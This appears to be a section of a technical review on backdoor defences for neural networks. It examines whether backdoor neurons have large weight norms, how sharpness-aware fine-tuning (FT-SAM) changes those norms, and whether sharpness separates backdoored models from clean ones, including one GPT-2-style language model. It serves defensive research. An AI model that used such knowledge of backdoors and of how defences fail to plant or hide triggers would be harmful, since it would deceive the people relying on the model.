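On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, pruning cut the average ASR of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the backdoors depended on the removed neurons. The neurons with high values also seem to matter little for ordinary images, because as Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold, ASR dropped to almost zero well before accuracy began to fall.

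The gap was smallest for the clean-label attack CLA, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack raises the bound less than the others. They write that about 10% ASR remained after pruning when CLA poisoned 1% of the data. Their table lists that result under 10% poisoning, but its rows are probably in reverse order, because the row labelled 1% nearly matches the main results, which used 10% poisoning.

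### Norms plotted against trigger response

Zheng and colleagues also plotted TAC against the bound for every layer of one network, which they had backdoored with the white-square attack. A few channels in some layers had extremely high TAC, and most of these had unusually high bounds too. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

Zhu and colleagues used the plain weight norm instead of the bound and covered more attacks, with one plot for each of the ten. All the plots use CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning ratio. They describe norm and TAC as "highly correlated" but again give no correlation coefficient. The plots have no layer label, but the paper's closely related analysis of norms and gradients uses the last convolutional layer.

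In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made similar plots for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 and also report a positive correlation. This support is not fully independent, since two of the four researchers had also worked on FT-SAM. The paper gives a correlation coefficient of 0.71, but it relates TAC to how well various methods detect poisoned images, not to weight norms.

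Zhang and colleagues plot only the 20% of neurons with the highest TAC. Such a plot can show that the most responsive neurons have large norms, but not how many neurons with equally large norms don't respond to the trigger, because most of those are in the other 80%. A defender who sees only the weights would need to know that number.

The evidence for the correlation comes mainly from looking at plots of one late layer in small image classifiers. The points slope upward, but the plots don't show how much of the variation in TAC the norm explains, or whether the slope is as steep for clean-label attacks as for the white square.

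### Larger than their ordinary work requires

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) drew on research into making networks smaller. Engineers often shrink a network by deleting the filters with the smallest norms, assuming that these contribute little. The assumption is plausible because weight decay keeps shrinking weights that aren't needed to keep the loss low. Li and colleagues asked whether backdoor filters fit this pattern.

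They measured importance by deleting one filter at a time. With $f$ for the full network, $f_{-k}$ for the network without filter $k$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the two measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{-k}(x),\, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big],$$

$$\Delta_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{-k}(T(x)),\, y_{\text{target}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(T(x)),\, y_{\text{target}})\big].$$

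A positive $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ means that deleting the filter makes the network worse on ordinary images, and a positive $\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$ means that deleting it weakens the backdoor. Unlike TAC, both measure a neuron's effect on the prediction.

Li and colleagues calculated both for filters in shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 models, under six attacks. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters with the same $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$. These filters are larger than usual for how little they contribute to ordinary accuracy.

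The proposed explanation is that a filter can contain some weights used for ordinary images and others used for the backdoor. Suppose the first group has a norm of 3 and the second a norm of 4. The filter then has a norm of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, but its effect on the network's output for ordinary images is only that of a clean filter with a norm of 3. This assumes that no weight is used for both, which is a simplification.

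This finding is narrower than Zhu and colleagues' claim. A clean filter that is important for classifying clean images might have a norm of 8, and a defender who removes the filters with the largest norms first would remove it before the backdoor filter with a norm of 5. The backdoor filter stands out only when the defender compares its norm with its importance. The defender can make that comparison without knowing the trigger, because $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ requires only clean images.

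Li and colleagues built a defence on this idea. It penalises each filter's norm while keeping the loss on clean images low, so large filters that contribute little shrink first. They report that the penalty alone was enough against the white-square attack and WaNet. It did not fully remove two more advanced backdoors, DFST and LIRA, whose filters may have unusually small norms and so look like unused ones. In DFST and LIRA, the attacker controls the training process rather than only poisoning the data.

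The complete method adds two steps and lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4.03%, though the ASR of DFST was still 20.40%. Channel-Lipschitzness pruning, which Li and colleagues ran for comparison, left both DFST and LIRA at about 60%, although it reduced the white square, Blended and Trojan attacks to below 3%. Backdoor neurons with large weights are therefore common in ordinary poisoning attacks, but a backdoor can work without them.

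### How much the correlation can show

Even a strong correlation between norm and TAC would be hard to interpret, because larger weights raise TAC automatically. Let $t$ be the change that the trigger causes in the input to a layer. Before any ReLU, a fully connected neuron's output changes by

$$|w \cdot t| = \|w\|_2 \, \|t\|_2 \, |\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the neuron's weights and the change. Doubling the weights doubles the response. If the angles had nothing to do with the trigger, neurons with larger norms would still have a higher TAC on average. A plot of norm against TAC could thus slope upward in a clean model, simply because a white square changes the image.

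There are two simple ways to check for this. One is to draw the same plot for a model trained on clean data and see whether its slope is shallower. The other is to divide TAC by the norm to measure how well the neuron's weights line up with the trigger. In the two-pixel example, this gives 0.05 for neuron A and 0.98 for neuron B. The plots by Zheng, Zhu, Zhang and their co-workers include neither check.

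Some evidence suggests that poisoning changes neurons beyond this automatic effect. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations in the last convolutional layer of a clean model and a backdoored one, using images with and without the trigger. The highest average was 0.57 in the clean model and 1.71 in the backdoored model. The backdoored model's neurons also responded more to triggered images than to clean ones. However, larger activations don't necessarily mean larger weights, because a neuron's response to the trigger can grow when its weights change direction, even if their norm stays the same.

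Rescaling can raise a ReLU neuron's norm and TAC tenfold without changing any prediction, so some of the spread in these plots could come from such differences in scale.

A correlation across a whole layer is also not enough for a defender to identify which neurons to remove. Suppose 20 of a layer's 512 neurons carry the backdoor, and all 20 are among the 100 with the largest norms. Removing those 100 would delete 80 neurons that have nothing to do with the backdoor, and large neurons tend to be useful in a normally trained network.

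FT-SAM does not need to pick out individual neurons this precisely, since it perturbs all the weights. But the correlation doesn't show that large weights make the backdoor work.

### Finding backdoor neurons by other signs

Several defences look for backdoor neurons without using weight norms. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) measures how much a change in a neuron affects the prediction, whereas channel-Lipschitzness pruning measures how much a change in the image can affect the neuron. ANP therefore depends on the neuron's outgoing weights, which the neuron's weight norm doesn't include. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ANP left an attack success rate of 1.32% for the Input-aware attack but 84.90% for Blended.

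*Preactivation distributions expose backdoor neurons* (2022), by the four researchers behind channel-Lipschitzness pruning, proposes another way to identify backdoor neurons, based on the values that neurons produce before the activation function. In backdoor neurons, these values have a clearly different distribution for poisoned images than for clean ones, for instance a different average or spread.

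Lin and colleagues instead make the model forget its ordinary task. They train it to increase the loss on clean images until its accuracy is no better than chance. They then add up how far each neuron's weights have moved:

$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left| w_{k,i}^{\text{after}} - w_{k,i}^{\text{before}} \right| ,$$

where NWC stands for neuron weight change and $i$ runs over the neuron's incoming weights. It may seem odd that forgetting clean images should reveal a backdoor. But when they repeated the exercise with triggered images, largely the same neurons moved the most. Lin and colleagues think that this is because the neurons' strong responses to the trigger make them easy to change, and that boosting those responses drowns out the signals for ordinary images.

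They then checked how well each criterion finds the neurons with the highest TAC. If a method selects 20% of a layer, for example, its score is the share of those neurons that are also in the top 20% by TAC. Random selection would score about 20%. Weight change scored highest at every percentage they tried, ahead of ANP, channel Lipschitzness, a method based on low activity, and one based on forgetting followed by recovery. The comparison did not include the plain weight norm, so we still don't know how well norms alone would do.

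Lin and colleagues also found that channel-Lipschitzness pruning barely worked on PreAct-ResNet18, the main network in the FT-SAM experiments, leaving an average ASR of 78.01% across eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Two of the five researchers had helped to invent the method, so the result is unlikely to reflect hostility to it or unfamiliarity with it. They suggest that the method fails because it combines each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it. The second convolution in each PreAct-ResNet18 block does not feed straight into batch normalisation, so the calculation does not fit it.

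Li and colleagues had much better results with the same method on an ordinary ResNet-18, but they also tuned its settings to each attack, whereas Lin and colleagues used the benchmark's recommended settings. Zhu and colleagues used raw norms, so the failure on PreAct-ResNet18 does not contradict the correlation they saw there. But because of that failure, Zheng and colleagues' successful pruning on ResNet-18 can't be taken as evidence about PreAct-ResNet18, the network in which FT-SAM was mainly tested.

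Neurons selected by weight change also contribute to clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues zeroed the weights of the most-changed neurons, adding neurons until ASR was at most 0.05%. For four attacks, this reduced clean accuracy from above 91% to between 70% and 76%. When they zeroed only the most-changed weights within the selected neurons, accuracy was between 81% and 83%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that some filters are used for both the backdoor and ordinary images. Part of the accuracy loss comes from removing whole neurons when only some of their weights carry the backdoor.

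## How does SAM change a neuron's weight norm?

Zhu and colleagues designed FT-SAM to shrink the weight norms of backdoor neurons, and the norms fell in their measurements. But the update rule doesn't guarantee this. SAM can make a neuron's norm smaller or larger, depending on what comes after the neuron in the network.

### What happened to the norms under FT-SAM

Zhu and colleagues' plots of norm against trigger-activated change (TAC) also show the norms after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning left them almost unchanged. FT-SAM lowered them overall, with the greatest change in the neurons that had the largest norms. The plots don't include numerical values for the decrease.

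Zhu and colleagues write that another plot, which shows how the weights are distributed, indicates that FT-SAM "uniformly depresses the norm for all neurons". The two descriptions are compatible if every norm falls by a similar percentage. If norms of 10 and 5 both fall by 20%, they become 8 and 4, so the larger one loses twice as much but is still twice the smaller. They also conclude that the network now relies more evenly on its neurons, which would require the largest norms to fall by a larger percentage than the rest, but they don't report percentages.

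Weight decay is too weak to explain a visible fall in the norms. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001, which together shrink every weight by one part in a million per step. Their momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step into later ones, raises this about tenfold. Over roughly 1,000 steps, weight decay alone would reduce the norms by about 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same weight decay and its norms barely moved, so the fall must come from SAM's gradients.

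### The shrinkage term that the algorithm leaves out

The objective of FT-SAM does contain a reason for weights to shrink. FT-SAM tries to lower the worst loss within reach of the current weights. To first order, that worst loss is

$$L(w) + \rho\,\|T_w g\|_2, \qquad \|T_w g\|_2 = \sqrt{w_1^2 g_1^2 + \cdots + w_d^2 g_d^2}\,.$$

The second part gets smaller if either the gradients or the weights get smaller. Differentiating the whole expression with respect to one weight $w_k$ gives

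$$g_k \;+\; \rho\,\frac{w_k\, g_k^2}{\|T_w g\|_2} \;+\; \sum_i H_{ki}\,\epsilon_i ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is FT-SAM's perturbation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The entry $H_{ki}$ measures how much the gradient for weight $k$ changes when weight $i$ moves.

The middle term always has the same sign as $w_k$, so subtracting it in a descent step moves the weight toward zero. It works like weight decay with a separate rate for each weight, which is higher where the gradient is larger. The last term depends on the curvature of the loss.

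FT-SAM doesn't follow this full derivative, however. It computes $\epsilon$, holds it fixed, and takes the gradient at $w + \epsilon$. To first order, that gradient is

$$g_k + \sum_i H_{ki}\,\epsilon_i .$$

Holding $\epsilon$ fixed removes the shrinkage term. That term existed only because the adaptive rule lets large weights move further, so shrinking a weight also reduces how far it can be perturbed. Plain SAM has no such term to lose, because its radius doesn't depend on the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) shows that the first-order form of a plain SAM step is exactly a gradient step on $L + \rho\|g\|_2$.

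Suppose a model has a single weight $w = 2$, with loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The gradient is 1 and the adaptive perturbation is 0.2. The full derivative is $1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3$, where the 0.1 is the shrinkage term. FT-SAM instead uses the gradient at 2.2, which is 1.2 because it omits the shrinkage term.

That is still larger than the ordinary gradient of 1, so FT-SAM moves this weight toward zero faster than ordinary descent does, but only because the minimum is closer to zero than the weight is. Starting from $w = 0.5$, the perturbation is −0.05 and FT-SAM's gradient is −0.55, compared with −0.5 for ordinary descent, so FT-SAM makes the weight grow faster. The curvature term can push in either direction, so any shrinkage depends on the shape of the loss around the particular model.

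The weights move only because SAM divides by the length of the gradient. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023) found in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that this division, which they call normalisation (unrelated to batch normalisation), lets SAM keep drifting along a continuous set of minima. Rescaled copies of a network that already fits its data form such a set, so SAM can change norms without changing predictions. The drift could go toward larger or smaller norms.

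### A filter that feeds into batch normalisation

The update rule suggests that the weight norm should grow for a filter that feeds directly into batch normalisation. The argument below is a derivation, not a measurement, and it assumes that batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, as it normally does during training.

Let $u$ be the filter's weights, $\epsilon_u$ their perturbation, and $\tilde g_u$ their gradient at the perturbed point. Because batch normalisation cancels any change in the filter's length, the gradient is always perpendicular to the filter's weights. At the perturbed point this means

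$$(u + \epsilon_u)\cdot \tilde g_u = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \cdot \tilde g_u = -\,\epsilon_u \cdot \tilde g_u .$$

SAM then goes back to $u$ and subtracts $\eta\,\tilde g_u$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The new squared norm is

$$\|u - \eta\,\tilde g_u\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + 2\eta\,\epsilon_u\cdot\tilde g_u + \eta^2\|\tilde g_u\|^2 .$$

The term with $\eta^2$ is never negative. Ordinary descent has a similar term, so it also makes such filters grow, but slowly. SAM adds the term with $\epsilon_u \cdot \tilde g_u$, which is positive as long as the perturbation still points uphill at the perturbed point. This holds for a small radius because SAM perturbs the weights in an uphill direction. A large radius could move the filter past a peak in the loss and reverse the sign.

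Suppose a filter has weights $u = (3, 4)$ and the loss is $1 - u_1/\|u\|$, which depends only on the filter's direction. The norm is 5 and the gradient is $(-0.128,\ 0.096)$. With a learning rate of 1, ordinary gradient descent raises the norm to 5.003. Plain SAM with $\rho = 0.5$ first moves the filter to $(2.6,\ 4.3)$, where the gradient is about $(-0.146,\ 0.088)$. Subtracting this gradient from the original weights gives a norm of about 5.020. The norm grows more under SAM because the gradient is perpendicular to the perturbed filter rather than the original one, so the step from the original weights points slightly outward.

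Weight decay pulls the other way. If its strength is $\lambda$, the norm shrinks only when, approximately,

$$\lambda\,\|u\|^2 \;>\; \epsilon_u\cdot\tilde g_u + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\tilde g_u\|^2 .$$

With FT-SAM's weight decay of 0.0001, the left side is 0.0025 for a filter of norm 5, while the right side in the example is about 0.099. A real network will have different values, but the comparison shows that a small slope can outweigh such weak weight decay. Over a long training run, a filter would tend to grow until the two sides balance.

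The missing shrinkage term would have prevented the growth caused by adaptive SAM. If the weights of a filter before batch normalisation double, their gradient halves, so $\|T_w g\|_2$ stays the same. Kwon and colleagues designed the adaptive rule to have this scale-invariance, which makes the full objective independent of the filter's norm. To first order, the shrinkage term would reduce the norm exactly as much as the curvature term increases it, but the algorithm omits the shrinkage term and keeps the curvature term.

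### Two layers that multiply each other

When there is no normalisation between two layers, plain SAM tends to even out their norms. The simplest case is again the neuron $a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(wx)$. Under ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, $w^2$ and $a^2$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant and a neuron that starts with $w = 20$ and $a = 0.3$ stays lopsided.

Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, proved that SAM behaves differently. They considered two groups of weights, $x$ and $y$, that a model multiplies together, and defined the imbalance as $B = \tfrac12(\|x\|^2 - \|y\|^2)$. With very small steps, ordinary training leaves $B$ constant, whereas under SAM it changes at the rate

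$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \rho\,\frac{\|g_x\|^2 - \|g_y\|^2}{\sqrt{\|g_x\|^2 + \|g_y\|^2}} + O(\rho^2),$$

where $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gradients for the two groups. The gradient for $x$ contains $y$ as a factor and the other way round, so the larger group usually has the smaller gradient. The rate then has the opposite sign to $B$, and the imbalance shrinks.

In the lopsided neuron, the gradient for $w$ is proportional to 0.3 and the gradient for $a$ to 20, so SAM lowers $w^2$ relative to $a^2$. In the balanced version with the same output, both weights are about 2.45. Moving to that version would cut the incoming weight by almost 90% without changing any predictions. If a neuron instead had a small incoming weight and a large outgoing one, its weight norm would grow.

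Li and colleagues proved that SAM can reduce the imbalance to zero when the two groups multiply to a single number and the data are noisy enough. When the groups multiply to a matrix, SAM reduces the imbalance only to a certain level. Noisier data speed up the balancing in both cases. Li and colleagues also tested SAM on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using LoRA. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to those weights. One matrix starts at zero, so the pair starts unbalanced. SAM reduced the imbalance in the early, middle and late layers that they plotted.

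The theorems are about plain SAM, so they don't readily explain why the largest norms fell most under FT-SAM. Plain SAM balances the neuron because it perturbs the small weight by a much larger percentage than the large one. With $\rho = 0.1$, it moves $a$ by a third of its value and $w$ by less than 0.01%. The adaptive rule moves both by the same percentage, about 7%, so $w^2$ and $a^2$ change at the same rate, as in ordinary descent, and the imbalance stays. In larger layers, adaptive SAM can still change the balance, but to first order the change doesn't depend on how the scale is divided between the two layers, so it doesn't systematically correct an imbalance.

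Zhu and colleagues also mean something else by balance. They compare neurons within one layer, whereas the theorems compare one layer with the next.

### Norms and features after training on clean data

The clearest measurements on clean data show that SAM increases weight norms. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained convolution-free image classifiers with and without SAM on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. They kept all other settings the same, including weight decay.

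| Network | Weight norm without SAM | Weight norm with SAM | Largest curvature without SAM | Largest curvature with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 269.3 | 353.8 | 738.8 | 20.9 |
| MLP-Mixer (Mixer-B/16) | 197.6 | 389.9 | 1644.4 | 22.5 |

SAM found much flatter solutions with larger weights, possibly because these networks also contain normalisation layers. If a later normalisation layer cancels the scale of some weights, making them larger means a perturbation of fixed length turns them by a smaller angle, which flattens the loss. Chen and colleagues report the norm of the whole network, so their figures don't show which weights grew.

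Norms can also rise in a network without any normalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a small "teacher" network with three hidden neurons to label random points, and trained a "student" with 100 hidden neurons to reproduce the labels. Training with a larger SAM radius gave the student larger weight norms. Many of its neurons also became inactive, and with the largest radius only 10 of the 100 were active on any training example.

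SAM silenced them without shrinking their weights to zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that each SAM step contains a component that lowers the input to the ReLU of every active neuron, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Once that input is negative for every example, the neuron outputs zero, however large its weights are. By itself this component also shortens the weight vector slightly, so the rest of the training must have more than made up for it. (They switched SAM off halfway through, because it slowed convergence.)

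The effect may not reach the neurons that matter most for a backdoor. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean images, so this component doesn't act on them during fine-tuning, though it would act on neurons that respond to both the trigger and clean images.

In deeper networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs. SAM lowered it in PreAct-ResNet18 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. To test whether low rank made SAM's models more accurate, they forced the rank down without SAM in a task of matching images to captions. The image retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, but the text retrieval error rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM lowered these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points, respectively. Low rank was therefore a side effect of SAM and not the source of its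 benefit, and a fall in weight norms could be a side effect too.

Much of SAM's effect may also not show up in filter norms. The learned scales and shifts in normalisation layers usually make up about 0.1% of a network's parameters. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) found that perturbing only these parameters often worked better than perturbing all of them. For a large ResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 80.71% without SAM, 83.11% with plain SAM on all parameters, and 84.19% with plain SAM on the normalisation parameters alone.

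Müller and colleagues also tried leaving these parameters out of the perturbation. This barely changed the accuracy of most versions of SAM, but adaptive SAM, which scales the perturbation to each weight as FT-SAM does, became significantly less accurate. Adaptive SAM could therefore weaken a channel by lowering its learned scale while the norm of its filter stays the same or grows.

### Why the layer matters for FT-SAM

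Zhu and colleagues examined norms most closely in the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18, which doesn't feed directly into batch normalisation. The argument that norms should grow doesn't apply there, so the fall they observed doesn't contradict it.

But none of the theory predicts that fall either. The shrinkage term is missing from the algorithm, the balancing theorems cover plain SAM, and weight decay is too weak to explain it. Only the curvature term remains, and its direction depends on the model and the data. The fall is best treated as an observation about one network on one dataset, not as a general effect of SAM on large weights.

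VGG19-BN would make a good test because all of its convolutions feed straight into batch normalisation. FT-SAM should therefore enlarge their norms, unless the radius of 6 is large enough to overshoot. Zhu and colleagues' plots of norms don't include this network.

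## Is it the smaller norms that remove the backdoor?

FT-SAM lowered the weight norms and removed the backdoors in the same runs. That doesn't show that one caused the other, because SAM also changes the direction of the weights, favours flatter parts of the loss and changes the features the network computes. Finding the cause requires changing one of these factors while keeping the others fixed. Zhu and colleagues report two experiments that partly do this. One shrinks the weights without SAM, and the other runs SAM without favouring large weights.

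### Penalising the norms directly

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 models on the usual 2,500 clean images with the loss

$$L(w) + \gamma\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The gradient of the penalty is $2\gamma w$, so with a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies every weight by $1 - 2\eta\gamma$ in addition to the ordinary update. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.01, that factor is 0.9998, and momentum makes the effect about ten times as strong. Over 1,000 steps, a weight that the clean images don't need would shrink to about 14% of its size. With $\gamma = 0.001$ it would only shrink to 82%, and with $\gamma = 0.05$ it would shrink to almost zero. Weights that the clean images need shrink less, because the ordinary gradient counteracts the penalty.

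The table gives averages over the six attacks in this experiment: the white square with one target class, Blended, Input-aware, LF, SSBA and Trojan.

| Fine-tuning method | Average ACC (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.001 | 92.5 | 44.2 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.005 | 91.7 | 12.2 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.01 | 89.9 | 6.5 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.05 | 39.3 | 6.2 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.1 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
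| FT-SAM | 92.4 | 3.1 |

Shrinking the weights clearly weakens backdoors. Against Blended, ASR fell from 82.22% with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.13%, 7.73% and 1.24% as the penalty rose to 0.01. The last is below FT-SAM's 4.91%, but accuracy fell about three points further. Penalties above 0.01 mostly destroy the classifier, with ACC between 28% and 49% at 0.05, depending on the attack.

The Input-aware attack behaved differently. The weakest penalty cut its ASR from 65.85% to 10.55%, but a penalty ten times as strong only cut it to 11.06%. FT-SAM reached 1.07% with better accuracy. If FT-SAM removed this backdoor only by making weights smaller, a stronger penalty should have come closer to its result.

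Zhu and colleagues don't report the norms after these runs, so readers can't compare the penalty and FT-SAM at equal norms. FT-SAM may shrink the weights that matter for the backdoor, while the penalty may have to shrink every weight to reach them.

Besides shrinking weights, the penalty can restart training that has stalled because the model already fits the clean images. Suppose a model scores the right class 6 points above the only other class, which gives the right class a probability of 99.75%. If smaller weights halve that lead to 3, the probability drops to 95.3%. The gradient with respect to the score is proportional to the missing probability, so it becomes about nineteen times as large. Training on the clean images then starts to change the weights again, in ways that have little to do with their size.

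With batch normalisation, the penalty also makes filters change direction faster. Halving a filter that feeds straight into batch normalisation leaves the output unchanged but doubles the filter's gradient. An update that used to turn the filter by 1% of its length now turns it by 4%, because the step is twice as long and the filter is half as long. Some of the fall in ASR may come from these faster changes of direction.

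Smaller norms alone may have no effect on a backdoor. In a ReLU network with three layers and no biases, halving every weight divides every class score by eight. The highest score stays the highest, with or without the trigger, so the backdoor still works. Shrinkage can only remove a backdoor if it weakens the trigger's signal relative to the others. For example, smaller filters in the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18 would increase the relative contribution of the shortcut that bypasses them.

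### SAM without the preference for large weights

The second experiment replaced the adaptive rule with plain SAM, which ignores the size of the weights. Average ASR over all ten attacks was 38.81% after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.19% with plain SAM and 2.47% with the adaptive version. Plain SAM therefore achieved about 95% of the adaptive version's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

More than half of the remaining gap comes from Trojan, whose ASR was 14.02% with plain SAM and 4.12% with the adaptive rule. Plain SAM did slightly better against the single-target white square and SIG, and clearly better against Blended (2.44% against 4.91%). The adaptive rule's advantage in accuracy is more consistent, with a higher ACC for all ten attacks and an average of 92.10% against 91.01%.

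Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the adaptive constraint helps, but don't support their conclusion that it is necessary. They also report plain SAM at only one radius, 0.5, which they chose to protect clean accuracy. Another radius might narrow or widen the gap.

This is evidence against the idea that FT-SAM works because it targets large weights. Smaller norms could still explain the backdoor's removal, since plain SAM may also have lowered them. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether it did.

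The results on VGG19-BN are harder to explain by smaller norms, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of every filter in that network. FT-SAM still cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 below 3%. It must have done so by changing the directions of the filters, the learned scales and shifts in batch normalisation, or the final fully connected layers. A lower learned scale would weaken a channel much as a smaller filter would in another network, so the explanation could still hold if it referred to how strongly a channel passes its signal on, which the weight norm doesn't measure.

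### Do backdoored models sit in sharper minima?

A rival explanation is based on sharpness and doesn't involve norms. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that a backdoored model reaches a sharper minimum than a clean model because it has to learn two data distributions, clean and poisoned. Moving the model to a flatter minimum should then remove the backdoor.

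Karim and colleagues measure sharpness by the curvature of the loss, using its matrix of second derivatives, $H$. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For the loss $\tfrac12(10w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10 and the trace is 11. They tracked $\lambda_{\max}$ while training one clean and four backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10. Once training had settled, after about 100 epochs, $\lambda_{\max}$ was much higher in the backdoored models than in the clean one.

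They also offer a theorem, but it proves less than they conclude from it. It states that the backdoored model's loss has a larger smoothness constant, which is an upper limit on curvature anywhere in the space of weights. A higher limit doesn't imply higher curvature at the point where training stops, so support for the claim has to come from the measurements.

Their defence, FIP, fine-tunes on clean images with two extra terms:

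$$L(w) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(w_i - \bar w_i)^2 .$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is used in place of the trace of $H$ because it takes less compute, so the first term rewards flatness. In the second term, $\bar w$ is the backdoored model's weights and $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix at those weights, calculated on clean images. This term keeps the weights that matter most for clean images close to their values in $\bar w$.

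In the four models for which the comparison is clearest, $\lambda_{\max}$ was between 564 and 716 before the defence and between 1.2 and 2.8 after it. But it also fell to between 8 and 11 after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which has no flatness term. Karim and colleagues read this as a sign that flatter minima are common to methods that remove backdoors. It fits equally well with flatness being a result of the removal. (ANP does prune neurons that are sensitive to perturbation, so it isn't entirely unrelated to sharpness.)

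They also ran an ablation that bears more directly on the cause, using a fast version of FIP. This version writes each layer's weight matrix as $U\Sigma V^T$ and trains only the singular values in $\Sigma$, which set how much the layer stretches its input along each of a fixed set of directions. For one layer with 819,200 weights, this leaves 256 numbers to train. Over eight attacks, fast FIP with its flatness term cut average ASR from 99.7% to 1.5%. Without that term, ASR still fell to 4.6%.

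Most of the removal therefore didn't need a term that explicitly pushes the model toward flatness. Karim and colleagues don't report the curvature for the run without that term, so the model may have become flatter anyway.

The fast version only changes amounts of stretching, but this can change the directions of individual neurons as well as their norms, so it doesn't clearly support the norm explanation. Suppose a neuron's weights are $3v_1 + 4v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Halving the second singular value gives $3v_1 + 2v_2$, which reduces the norm from 5 to about 3.6 and changes the neuron's direction.

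Karim and colleagues also let an attacker add the flatness penalty while training on poisoned data. The strongest penalty they tried weakened the white-square attack but did not prevent it. ASR fell from 100% to 76.04%, and ACC was 91.68%.

### Telling clean models from backdoored ones by sharpness

If backdoors made minima sharper, sharpness should separate backdoored models from clean ones. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* with two measures, both of which use the clean training images.

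The static measure is $\rho\,\|T_w g\|_2$, the same first-order quantity that appears in FT-SAM's objective. Directional sharpness instead tests how the model reacts to SAM. It runs a few SAM steps, each on a small batch, and records the sharpness $s_t$ and the loss $L_t$ on that batch. The result is the standard deviation of

$$\log\!\left(\frac{s_t^2}{L_t} + \varepsilon\right)$$

over the steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A model in a wide, flat region should give steady values, and a model near steep slopes should give erratic ones.

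Tan and colleagues reason that a measure on the full dataset can miss steep slopes because the gradients of different images cancel. For example, if two images have the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, each gradient has a length of about 3.2, but their average is $(0, 1)$, which has a length of 1. Gradients are less likely to cancel in small batches. Tan and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that gradients differ more between images in backdoored models, but they don't measure this themselves.

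They compared each backdoored model with a clean model that had nearly the same accuracy on clean data. The table shows how many times higher each measure was in the backdoored model.

| Pair of models | Directional sharpness | Static sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN, BadNets attack | 16 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18, BadNets attack | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| ResNet-18, sharpness-aware poisoning attack | 63 | 4.6 |
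| Small GPT-2-style language model | 19 | 1.6 |

(The sharpness-aware attack uses SAM-style perturbations to design poisoned images that survive retraining.)

The backdoored model was sharper in all four pairs, which agrees with Karim and colleagues. But for the BadNets attack on ResNet-18, the static measure differed by only 3%, so FT-SAM's objective would hardly have distinguished the two models. This small difference doesn't contradict the curvature measurements, because the static measure depends on the gradient, which is small at any minimum, however sharp. Each setting has only one reported ratio, and the ratios vary considerably even between the two ResNet-18 rows.

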